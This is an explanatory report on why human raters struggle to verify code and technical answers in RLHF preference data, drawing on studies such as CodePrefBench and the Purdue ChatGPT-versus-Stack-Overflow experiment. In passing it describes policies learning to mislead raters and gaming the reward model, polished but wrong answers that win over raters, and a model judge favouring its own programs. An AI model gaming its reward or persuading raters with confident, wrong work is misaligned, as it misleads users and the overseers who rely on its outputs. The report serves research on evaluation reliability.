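# Human raters' limited ability to verify code and technical answers in preference data

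## How human preferences about code become training data

Developers of chatbots and coding assistants train their models partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same request and records which one they think is better. The developers use many thousands of these records to adjust the model so that it writes more of what people chose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This report calls the people who compare answers "raters"; published work also calls them labellers, annotators, evaluators or contractors. The method depends on raters telling good answers from bad ones, which they often cannot do for programs and technical explanations.

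Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the highest temperature in a list of daily readings. Program A comes with a short introduction, clear variable names and a comment on every step. It sets the highest temperature to zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger reading. Program B is a few uncommented lines with single-letter names, and it starts from the first reading instead of zero. The rater tries both on 12, 19 and 15 degrees, and both return 19. If every reading is below zero, Program B still returns the right answer, but Program A wrongly returns zero. The rater doesn't think to test readings below zero and picks Program A.

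A preference pair records that choice. It contains the request, the two programs, and a label showing that the rater preferred Program A. It doesn't include the temperatures the rater tried or the reason Program A looked better.

### From a choice to a reward

Most later systems use a method that comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that only continued text. They first trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type). The model then produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked them, with each contractor seeing four to nine answers at a time. This gathers comparisons much faster than showing pairs one by one,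 because ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36.

The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single score for an answer to a given prompt. In the last stage, the model that writes the answers, known in this role as the policy, responded to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response in place of the raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher-scoring responses. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because a policy optimized too strongly for the score produces answers that score well without being good.

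Requests about code were very rare in the InstructGPT training data. The largest group of prompts, 46%, asked for open-ended writing such as stories. The training method that developers later applied to code was therefore worked out mostly on other kinds of requests.

Some teams ask raters how much better one answer is, not just which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training the reward model, however, the team reduced each rating to which answer the rater preferred, so the training data didn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

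To get from wins to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer A on prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability, and a high score does not by itself mean that a program works.

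Training makes the recorded choices more probable under the reward model. For each pair, the procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice, and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. In the temperature example, if the reward model initially scores the working Program B one point above the broken Program A, the rater's recorded choice of Program A has a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31. If Program A were one point ahead, the loss would be 0.31. The training step therefore raises the broken program's score and lowers the working program's score, which is the correct update for the recorded choice.

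The reward model learns to predict which answer raters would choose. The standard version takes the text of the prompt and the answer as input and does not run the program. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the rater used to judge the kind of material in the sample. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call the binary logit, to estimate from people's choices how much they value each option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the learned score as an approximation of human preferences and distinguishes it from the true reward, which nobody observes.

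Some developers train without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. The policy still learns from the raters' choices.

### Correctness, judgement and imitation

Whether a program works, whether a rater thinks it works, and how highly a reward model scores it are different things. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished them in an experiment on programming problems, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests that came with its problem, 34 on average. Their raters, who were college students, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they instead used a quick automatic check of whether the program passed the two simplest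 tests. They chose this check because a pilot study had shown that their raters mostly wrote simple tests.

The students' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test check and at 0.49 with the full set of tests. The difference is modest and the study had only ten programming raters, but it is consistent with people judging a program largely by how it handles easy input.

Even the full set of tests can miss errors, since a program can pass 34 tests and fail a 35th. Researchers call the best verdict they can get an oracle, whether it comes from a thorough test suite or from experts without a time limit. An oracle label is that verdict on one answer. These labels cost too much to collect for every answer in a large training run, so developers rely instead on quick human judgements, and then on a model trained to imitate those judgements.

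Agreement among raters does not establish that they are correct. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of raters outside the training group with 70%. These figures compare raters' choices with other raters' choices or with a model's predictions, so they do not measure whether the preferred answers were correct. Two raters who both test the temperature programs with 12, 19 and 15 degrees will agree about them, even if both are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference data with the labels in a mathematical dataset, noting that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward confidence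 even when the answer is wrong.

The InstructGPT team instructed its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when criteria conflicted in labeling the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

Once oracle labels exist, researchers can measure how far raters go astray. Take ten programs, of which six are correct and four are wrong, and a rater who accepts or rejects each one:

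| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong programs | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The approval rate is the share of all answers that the rater accepts, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The evaluation error rate is the share of verdicts that are mistaken. The rater accepted three wrong programs and rejected one correct program, so this rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. It matters most for code because it gives the chance that the rater accepts a faulty program.

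A developer without oracle labels sees only the bottom row of the table, which can be misleadingly reassuring. Another rater might accept four of the six correct programs and two of the four wrong ones. The approval rate would then be 60%, the same as the true share of correct programs, but four of the ten verdicts would be wrong.

These measures assume that the rater judges each answer on its own, but a preference pair records only which of two answers the rater preferred. If both programs are broken, one is still recorded as the winner. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternatives. Such a choice is still useful information if the rater can tell which program is less broken.

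### Questions of fact and matters of taste

Two answers to a coding question can differ in correctness or in style. A function meant to return the highest reading from a list of temperatures is correct only if it does so for every list. Technical explanations can also be right or wrong. For example, the claim that Python stores a list as a chain of linked nodes is false, however clearly it is explained, because Python uses an array. How many comments a program should have, what to call its variables and how to lay it out are matters of taste, and experienced developers disagree about them.

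*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents CodePrefBench, a collection of 1,364 pairs of programs for testing how well people and models choose between them. In 660 of the pairs, one program is correct and the other fails its tests. Another 207 pairs contain a secure program and a vulnerable one, as judged by an automatic code analyser, and 352 contain a fast program and a slow one, as measured by a count of processor instructions. No such automatic check exists for the remaining 145 pairs, so the team asked developers which program they would use and kept a pair only if its three raters did not contradict each other.

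The boundary between these categories is not entirely clear. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also separates properties with a verifiable best solution from properties without one, but it puts speed in the second group. It is usually impractical to establish that no faster program exists, but anyone can measure which of two programs runs faster. A rater with a preference pair only has to compare the two, so speed is treated here as a matter of fact. Yin and colleagues' distinction matters more for choosing a training method. In their experiments, imitating good solutions alone was more stable for correctness and security, whereas adding comparisons helped with speed, complexity and conciseness.

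A preference pair records the rater's judgments of fact and taste as a single choice. The rater who picked the commented temperature program was right about the comments, but the label applies to the whole program. The reward model must learn from many other pairs whether people liked the comments, the layout or the arithmetic.

When code can be tested automatically, developers now draw much of the reward from tests that run the program and give credit only if it passes. Human preferences still matter for qualities that tests cannot measure, such as the clarity of an explanation. Lambert reports in the September 2026 edition of the textbook that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

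### Why raters were expected to manage

Collecting preference data relies on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, which Lambert names as one of the core intuitions behind such data. The idea is sensible and holds for many tasks. For example, someone who couldn't write a sorting program can still see at a glance whether a list of names is in alphabetical order.

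The method's early uses also gave people reason to trust it. Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and then to improve text summaries. People could see a simulated robot's behaviour in a short clip and, with some patience, compare a summary with the original text.

With a program, by contrast, the rater cannot see most of the behaviour being judged. The rater sees the code, and perhaps its output for a few inputs, but has to judge how it handles every input a user might supply. To reject the faulty temperature program, the rater has to think of a week below zero or notice what the starting value of zero implies, which is much the same insight its author needed to write it correctly. The advantage of judging over producing is therefore smaller for code, and it may vanish for longer programs, where the reader must first reconstruct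 what the author intended.

Raters cannot always check code by running it. Liu and colleagues note that a fragment may be incomplete, or may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software, which a reader can hardly guess from the code. In their view, labelling programs takes experienced developers who analyse and test them in detail. The InstructGPT team instead used a screening test to find contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers.

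## How raters check an answer, and what time and expertise limit

Before choosing between the two temperature programs, a rater can compare the code with the request, trace it by hand, run it, write tests for it, or look up how its functions behave. Each check finds some faults and misses others, and a rater usually has only a few minutes for all of them.

### What each check can find

Reading the code takes the least effort. Most readers take the request one requirement at a time and look for the part of the code that deals with it. This works well for finding omissions. For example, if the function must skip missing readings and the code has nothing to handle them, a careful reader will probably notice. Readers are more likely to miss a fault when the code has a part for every requirement but one of those parts is wrong. Program A matches the request point by point, but its fault is in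 a starting value that isn't mentioned in the request.

Tracing means working through the code by hand for one particular input. Take a week with readings of −5 and −3. Program A starts from 0, keeps 0 because neither reading is larger, and returns 0. The trace exposes the fault and its cause, but only because the rater picked a cold week. Tracing also quickly gets slower as the code gets longer. Tracking three variables through a ten-step loop is already hard work, and few people would try to trace a 300-line program.

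Running the program gives the same result in a second and without mistakes. It also catches crashes and missing imports, which readers easily overlook. But it doesn't show why a result is wrong, and often the rater can't run the code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), who trained reward models for code in the *Themis* project, point out that programs without outside dependencies are very rare in practice.

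Testing a program means comparing its output with an expected result, so the rater must know the right answer. The highest of three temperatures is easy to find, but working out a tax calculation by hand may take longer than all the other checks together. With a preference pair, the rater can partly avoid this problem by running both programs on the same input and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. If they agree, as when both temperature programs returned 19, the rater learns very little.

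Raters can settle what a language or library does by checking its documentation. This is often the main check on a technical explanation, where there may be nothing to run. In one security pair from CodePrefBench, both programs pass text to the operating system. One uses Python's `os.popen`, which hands the text to a command shell, so an attacker can insert their own command. The other uses `subprocess.run`, which starts the intended program directly. Liu and colleagues report that all three developers who judged this pair chose the vulnerable program. The Python documentation describes the difference, but a rater has to suspect that it matters before looking it up.

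### What a few tests leave undetected

Suppose that a wrong program fails on a share $p$ of the inputs a rater might try, and that the rater picks $n$ of these inputs independently. The chance that every test passes is

$$P(\text{all pass}) = (1 - p)^n.$$

If the program fails on 20% of inputs, three tests will all pass 51% of the time, rising to 86% if it fails on only 5%. The rater would need 14 tests for a 95% chance of catching the fault at the 20% failure rate, and 59 at the 5% rate. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues wrote 2.4 tests per program on average.

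Even these figures overstate how often real raters would find the bug, because real tests are not independent. More testing helps only if the new tests differ from the old ones, and someone who has tried 12, 19 and 15 degrees has more or less run one test three times. If one rater in five always tries a week of frost and the other four never do, the program still fails on 20% of the inputs tried, averaged over all raters. But it now passes three tests with 80% of the raters instead of 51%, and it would pass thirty tests with the same 80%.

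A user can also see a quite different failure rate than a rater does. For example, a user who records winter temperatures in Yakutsk will get a wrong answer every day for months.

People write simple, similar tests partly because they can work out the expected results in their head, and partly because requests often include an example or two that is easy to copy. They also tend to look for a failing case only once something seems wrong. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked ten programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. In 29 of the 50 judgements, the programmer decided that the assertion was wrong, and in 18 of those they worked through an example that made it fail. In 14 of the 18, the example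 confirmed a suspicion they had already formed by reading or by intuition. A few participants occasionally tried to break an assertion that looked right.

Raters also tend to try only inputs that the task allows. Paul and colleagues note that the usual tests do the same and can therefore miss a program that breaks the agreed rules about which inputs it accepts.

### How well experienced developers choose

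The human study behind CodePrefBench provides the most detailed evidence on how people choose between programs. Liu and colleagues assembled a team of 18 software developers. Two thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. In Python, 43% rated themselves advanced and the rest intermediate. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers scored the majority's verdict against test results, instruction counts or security analysis.

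The developers took an average of 7.8 minutes per judgement, or 23.4 person-minutes for the three judgements on each pair. The slowest 1% of judgements took more than 26 minutes. Judgements averaged 6.8 minutes for correctness pairs and about 9 for efficiency and security pairs. The developers' notes suggest this was because they could check correctness by trying out the programs, whereas speed and security required specialised knowledge.

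Liu and colleagues summarise the outcome by saying that 15.1% to 40.3% of tasks remained unsolved. That range is easy to misread as a share of wrong choices. The scoring gave half a point whenever the developers reached no preference, so the range is the score they lost, and it mixes errors with ties. The published scores come with margins that make it possible to separate the two:

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
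|---|---|---|---|
| Majority chose the better program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| No preference | 18.8% | 10.6% | 74.0% |
| Majority chose the worse program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Published score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Judgements with "very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Judgements with "low" confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The developers judged correctness fairly well. When the majority picked a program, it was the right one about 93% of the time. Most of the lost score came from pairs in which only one program worked and the developers could not choose between them. They were more willing to choose when judging efficiency, but they were wrong more often and picked the slower program in almost one pair in five. On security, they mostly saw no difference between a safe program and a vulnerable one.

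The harm from ties depends on how the model developer collects preferences. If raters may record a tie, the developer can drop the pair from the data. If raters must choose and do so at random, half of the ties become errors, and the share of wrong labels would equal the 15.1% for correctness and the 40.3% for security. Raters who choose by how the program looks could do better or worse.

Raters did not report "low" confidence for any judgement in any category. This is partly understandable for security, since a developer can feel sure that two programs are equally safe. But a team could not have used the confidence ratings to find the pairs that needed rechecking.

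Several features of the study probably made the task easier than ordinary rating. The correctness pairs came from collections of short, self-contained exercises, and each pair was built to have a clear winner. The correct program was always a human-written reference solution and the wrong one came from a language model, so raters might have picked up hints from the style. The published scores also come from the combined votes of three developers, and a single developer would probably do somewhat worse.

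Voting helps less than expected because raters can all miss the same detail. In one correctness pair, the task was to split a string at spaces or commas and to count lower-case letters with odd character codes. All three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". If each had an independent one-in-five chance of missing this detail, all three would miss it in only one of 125 cases. The true figure must be higher, because a detail that one person easily misses is easy for others to miss too. In another pair, the developers could not tell the programs apart because they did not consider an input of zero.

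### Developers compared with models

Liu and colleagues gave the same pairs to a range of language models. The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, compared with 68.9% for the best model, Llama 3.1 405B. For a task about extending a string into the shortest palindrome, developers consistently chose the correct program, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 made false claims about how the code behaved. Liu and colleagues concluded that models tended to focus on part of a program and miss how the whole worked, whereas people followed the overall logic but overlooked details. The best model did better than the developers on the other two properties, scoring 81.2% for efficiency and 99.5% for security.

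Those models date from 2024, and later ones judge code much better. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 26 models could pick the correct program from pairs written for programming-contest problems, without running either one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 58.3% of the time, not far above guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.0%. Some models' accuracy shifted by up to 14 percentage points when the order of the two programs was reversed. In 2026, the largest reward model from Paul and colleagues reached 94.3% accuracy on the correctness pairs in their own collection.

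Neither study measured people on the same pairs, so the results don't show how far people are now ahead or behind. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of problems is nearly 24 points, which is larger than the 19 points by which developers beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on CodePrefBench. People have therefore probably lost their advantage on short, self-contained programs.

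*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (March 2026) reports that 13 automated judges, including GPT-5, matched developers' choices less often than other people did. The human figure rests on only 30 examples, and the comparison measures agreement about which code people prefer, so it leaves open whether people or automated judges are better at spotting a program that doesn't work.

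### People reviewing AI-written code

Few controlled experiments have examined this question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how reviewers handle AI-written contributions to software projects, lists automation bias, fatigue and calibration among the topics researchers have yet to investigate in controlled and field studies.

In their main experiment, Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by an older OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4). The participants had to assume that the function was right and say whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but caught only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which is a false positive rate of 51% as defined in the earlier table.

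The widest gap was for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements common to two lists, where 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion and 10% caught the incorrect one. The incorrect assertion fails when the first list contains a shared element twice. With [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Neither of the two examples in the function's description has a repeat in its first list, so a participant who tried them would have seen the assertion pass both times.

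Participants who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. For correct assertions, the time was about the same whether participants judged them correctly or not. This fits the idea that finding a fault takes extra work and that people often stop before finding it, although slower participants may also have been more careful in other ways. Confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether the participant was right or wrong, so it didn't help identify mistaken judgments.

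A written explanation of the assertion didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that omitted one of the assertion's conditions led to worse judgements than exact ones, but people felt more confident with the incomplete ones than with no explanation.

The size of these effects is tentative. Kaufman and Murali set out to study explanations and noticed the difference between correct and incorrect assertions only during the analysis. Assertions are also terse and abstract, and programmers might do better with ordinary code that they can run. But the functions were short and participants had only one line to check, far less than most raters of code have to check.

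Field data are closer to everyday work but harder to interpret. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined more than 33,000 code changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects and identified 675 that concerned security. These changes introduced a few recurring weaknesses, such as openings for command injection, and project maintainers accepted many of the flawed changes. When maintainers rejected a change, it was often because the discussion had gone quiet or tests were missing. Maintainers may have noticed some of the flaws they accepted, since they sometimes accept an imperfect change and fix it later. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers with access to the whole project and a stake in the outcome also let flaws through.

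### Which kind of expertise helps

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, knowledge of Python or practice in writing assertions predicted participants' accuracy. Most participants had programmed for between one and ten years, so the result may not apply to beginners or to people with decades of experience. It suggests that a developer can't fix the problem just by hiring raters with a few more years of experience.

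Raters also need knowledge of the particular subject. The CodePrefBench developers were competent programmers, but without security training they saw no difference in about three quarters of the security pairs. Results from outside programming show how much a lack of subject knowledge can limit people's judgment, although they come from examination questions rather than preference data.

GPQA (2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised a mistake. Highly skilled people from outside the field reached 34%, after spending more than 30 minutes per question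 on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

After half an hour of searching, capable people scored only nine points above chance. A rater who compares two explanations of an unfamiliar topic is in a similar position. They can look up each claim, but they may not know which claims the answer depends on or how to interpret what they find. The comparison is limited because GPQA consists of questions picked to defeat this kind of search, while many questions that people ask a chatbot are far easier to look up. A rater also sees two worked answers, and a disagreement between them can at least show where to look.

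### What a few minutes can buy

Time is the other constraint. At 7.8 minutes per judgement, one person gets through about 60 pairs in an eight-hour day. Paul and colleagues assembled a training collection of more than 350,000 pairs of programs, mainly from the revision histories of public projects, programming contests and answers with deliberately added errors. Having three developers judge each pair at the pace of the CodePrefBench team would have taken about 136,000 hours, or nearly 70 years for one person working full time. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair based on California's minimum wage, and experienced programmers charge considerably more.

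Having plenty of time does not guarantee a thorough check. In an OpenAI experiment, contractors who spent about 50 minutes on an answer still missed bugs.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) shows the other extreme. It is a collection of 2,500 very hard questions that subject experts wrote to test language models. This is again not preference data, but its reviewers had a similar task: deciding whether a technical answer, submitted with a rationale, was correct. Their instructions limited them to five minutes for checking each rationale, according to Ríos (2025). They did not have to carry out a full accuracy check, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

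FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using a literature-searching AI agent and independent experts. According to Ríos, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's makers, responded by running its own check, which put the error rate at 18%, and revising the paper.

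Even the lower figure is high for an answer key, but the reviewers' five-minute limit can't explain all of the errors. Before reviewers saw the questions, the organisers kept only those that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer almost always passes that filter. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions had a wrong key and that models could answer 90% of the sound ones. About 10 sound questions would survive along with all 5 faulty ones, so the filter would raise the share of faulty questions from 5% to about a third.

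## Why a wrong answer can win the comparison

A rater who runs out of time still has to record a choice. If the checks haven't shown which answer is correct, the choice rests on plausibility, meaning how correct an answer looks to someone who has not verified it. Suppose that one of two programs is broken. The rater finds the fault with probability $c$, and a rater who misses it picks the broken program with probability $w$. Then

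$$P(\text{broken program wins}) = (1 - c)\,w.$$

Suppose a rater compares a working program with a broken one, notices the fault half the time, and otherwise picks at random. The rater will choose the broken program 25% of the time. If the broken program is better presented, and the rater therefore picks it 80% of the time when they miss the fault, that figure rises to 40%. Completeness, a confident tone, tidy formatting, explanatory comments and length can all make a rater who misses the fault more likely to pick the broken program.

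A good explanation is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when a language model wrote it than when a person did. People who explain each step carefully have often thought carefully about it too, so it is reasonable to go by appearance when judging their answers. A language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a broken program and a working one.

### What ChatGPT got wrong

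Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University (2024) studied this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, using a sample of 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The sample balanced popular and obscure questions, old and new ones, and questions about concepts, procedures and debugging. In 2023 they put each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

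Two of the researchers checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources. The labelling took about 216 hours of work, or 25 minutes per answer. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. A single misused term was enough to make an answer count as incorrect, so some of these answers would still have helped the person who asked.

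The most common problem was misunderstanding the question, which ChatGPT did in 54% of the faulty answers. False statements of fact appeared in 36%, faulty code in 28% and misused terms in 12%, and some answers contained several kinds of error. In one case, a web page did not show its file-upload control. The human answer pointed out that the input field needed a suitable identifier. ChatGPT instead suggested setting the file path differently and discussed browser security rules, the kind of advice that can be accurate in every sentence without fixing the page.

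Of the errors in code, 48% were wrong logic and 39% were wrong uses of a library or function, including some that did not exist. Incomplete code made up 11%, and syntax errors only 2%. A syntax error normally stops a program from running, so the rater learns of it without effort. A program with faulty logic often runs and returns a result, and the rater has to work out that the result is wrong.

### How programmers judged the answers

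Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human ones. Eleven were students and one was a professional engineer, all with three to eight years of programming experience. The researchers drew eight questions from their sample, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly. They gave both answers the same visual style and did not reveal which was which.

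Participants rated each answer, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All ran code from at least one answer. Each had 20 minutes in total, and together they rated 56 pairs, which works out to just over four minutes per pair.

Participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

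In interviews, seven participants said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful and its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their lack of expertise. Four said they liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of the answer they preferred, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

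### How much the experiment shows

The 77% figure is easy to misread, because on the whole participants could tell which source was better. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT. They also found the human answers more concise and more useful. The two sources scored about the same only on comprehensiveness.

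The 77% also has to be compared with the share of ChatGPT answers shown to participants that were wrong, which was five of eight, or 62.5%. If participants had ignored correctness, about the same share of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT about 20 times, and about 15 of those answers were wrong. If each of 20 preferred answers had a 62.5% chance of being wrong, 15 or more would be wrong about 18% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that errors made ChatGPT's answers more attractive, but it also gives no sign that participants favoured ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

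For preference data, the more useful figure is how often a wrong answer beat a correct one. If participants rated the eight questions about equally often, around 35 of the 56 pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer, and that answer won in about 15 of them, or 43%. This estimate is rough, partly because the published percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of pairs. With only eight questions, one or two unusual ones could also shift it considerably.

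Participants guessed correctly which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, even though the answers were presented in a uniform way, so their opinions of ChatGPT may have swayed them for or against its answers. The reasons they gave in interviews may also be wrong, because people don't always know what influenced them.

Although half the participants blamed a lack of expertise, the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking wrong answers. Kaufman and Murali also found no link between experience and accuracy. But a study this small could have detected only a large effect. Participants could also skip questions on unfamiliar topics, which probably removed some of the cases where expertise would have mattered most.

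GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the 52% error rate doesn't describe current models. Even at the time, GPT-4 correctly answered 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. But raters still have only a few minutes for each pair and find a clear explanation persuasive. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot. Preference pairs usually contain two model-written answers, which tend to be more alike in style than a ChatGPT answer and a Stack Overflow post, so raters should choose an answer for its polish less often than they did in this experiment.

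### Confident wording

Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers and the human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT hedged less, using about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but it did not use significantly more words expressing certainty, such as "always". Human answers also warned more often about the side effects of a solution.

Such warnings help the reader, but raters may take them as a sign that the writer is unsure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects judgements. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked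 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers reported more in the cautious ones.

An earlier part of the study helps explain this. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's statements false, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression that affects how they judge each quality. If so, asking raters to score correctness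 separately would not fully protect that score from the effects of presentation.

The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall quality score more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did. Raters may therefore score a wrong answer higher than a refusal.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that confidence raised the quality scores. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this second finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

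None of these tasks involved programming, and the crowdworkers were not chosen for technical knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that their error labels were not strictly unbiased. The results probably apply more to technical explanations than to programs, since a confident introduction doesn't change a program's output when a rater runs it.

### Comments and length

A comment can reassure a rater about the part of a program that is broken. Suppose the line in Program A that sets the highest temperature to zero has the comment "start below any possible reading". A rater checking whether the program handles every case may read the comment, conclude that the author thought of cold weather, and move on. Without the comment, the rater would have had to ask why the value starts at zero.

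Liu and colleagues trained two small language models to choose between programs. They normally removed all comments from the code, partly because they worried that model-written comments could make faulty code "sound right". When they left the comments in, accuracy on the 660 correctness pairs fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for the larger model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the smaller one. Results for speed and security changed much less.

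The comments may have confused the models rather than persuaded them, because the models had trained on programs without comments. Training on commented programs gave mixed results. The larger model judged correctness much worse, at 52.1%, while the smaller one improved slightly to 60.5%.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, which of two programs was better, telling it to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. The model tended to favour its own program, although the request didn't reveal who had written which. This tendency disappeared after the researchers removed comments, docstrings (written descriptions at the start of a function) and type labels and renamed the variables. These changes did not affect how many programs passed their tests. The researchers made them all at once, so the result doesn't show how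 much the comments alone mattered.

Both experiments used models as judges, so human raters might react differently. Neither study showed people the same faulty program with and without comments. The second experiment still suggests that telling a judge to ignore presentation may not be enough.

The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer answers usually also contain more explanation. When Barkhordar and Thapa asked models to pick out their own program from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one. In the Purdue study, ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer than the human ones on average, and participants rated them as equally comprehensive but less concise. A longer answer may therefore look thorough and still annoy the reader.

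### Legitimate differences in taste

A rater can also have good reasons to prefer more comments or shorter code. Yin and colleagues, for example, include conciseness among the qualities people value, because concise code is easier to read and maintain. Such a preference is a problem for training only if it overrides correctness or the developer mistakes it for a judgement of correctness.

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied how far experts share these tastes. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in commenting, division into functions, computational complexity or readability. For the commenting pairs, a language model added comments to programs that had few, and the researchers reviewed the results.

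The 73 annotators had computer science degrees and backgrounds in software engineering, and had passed a test on recognising the differences in question. Three of them rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0 (strong preference for the first) to 5 (strong preference for the second), with no neutral option. The researchers told the annotators how the programs differed.

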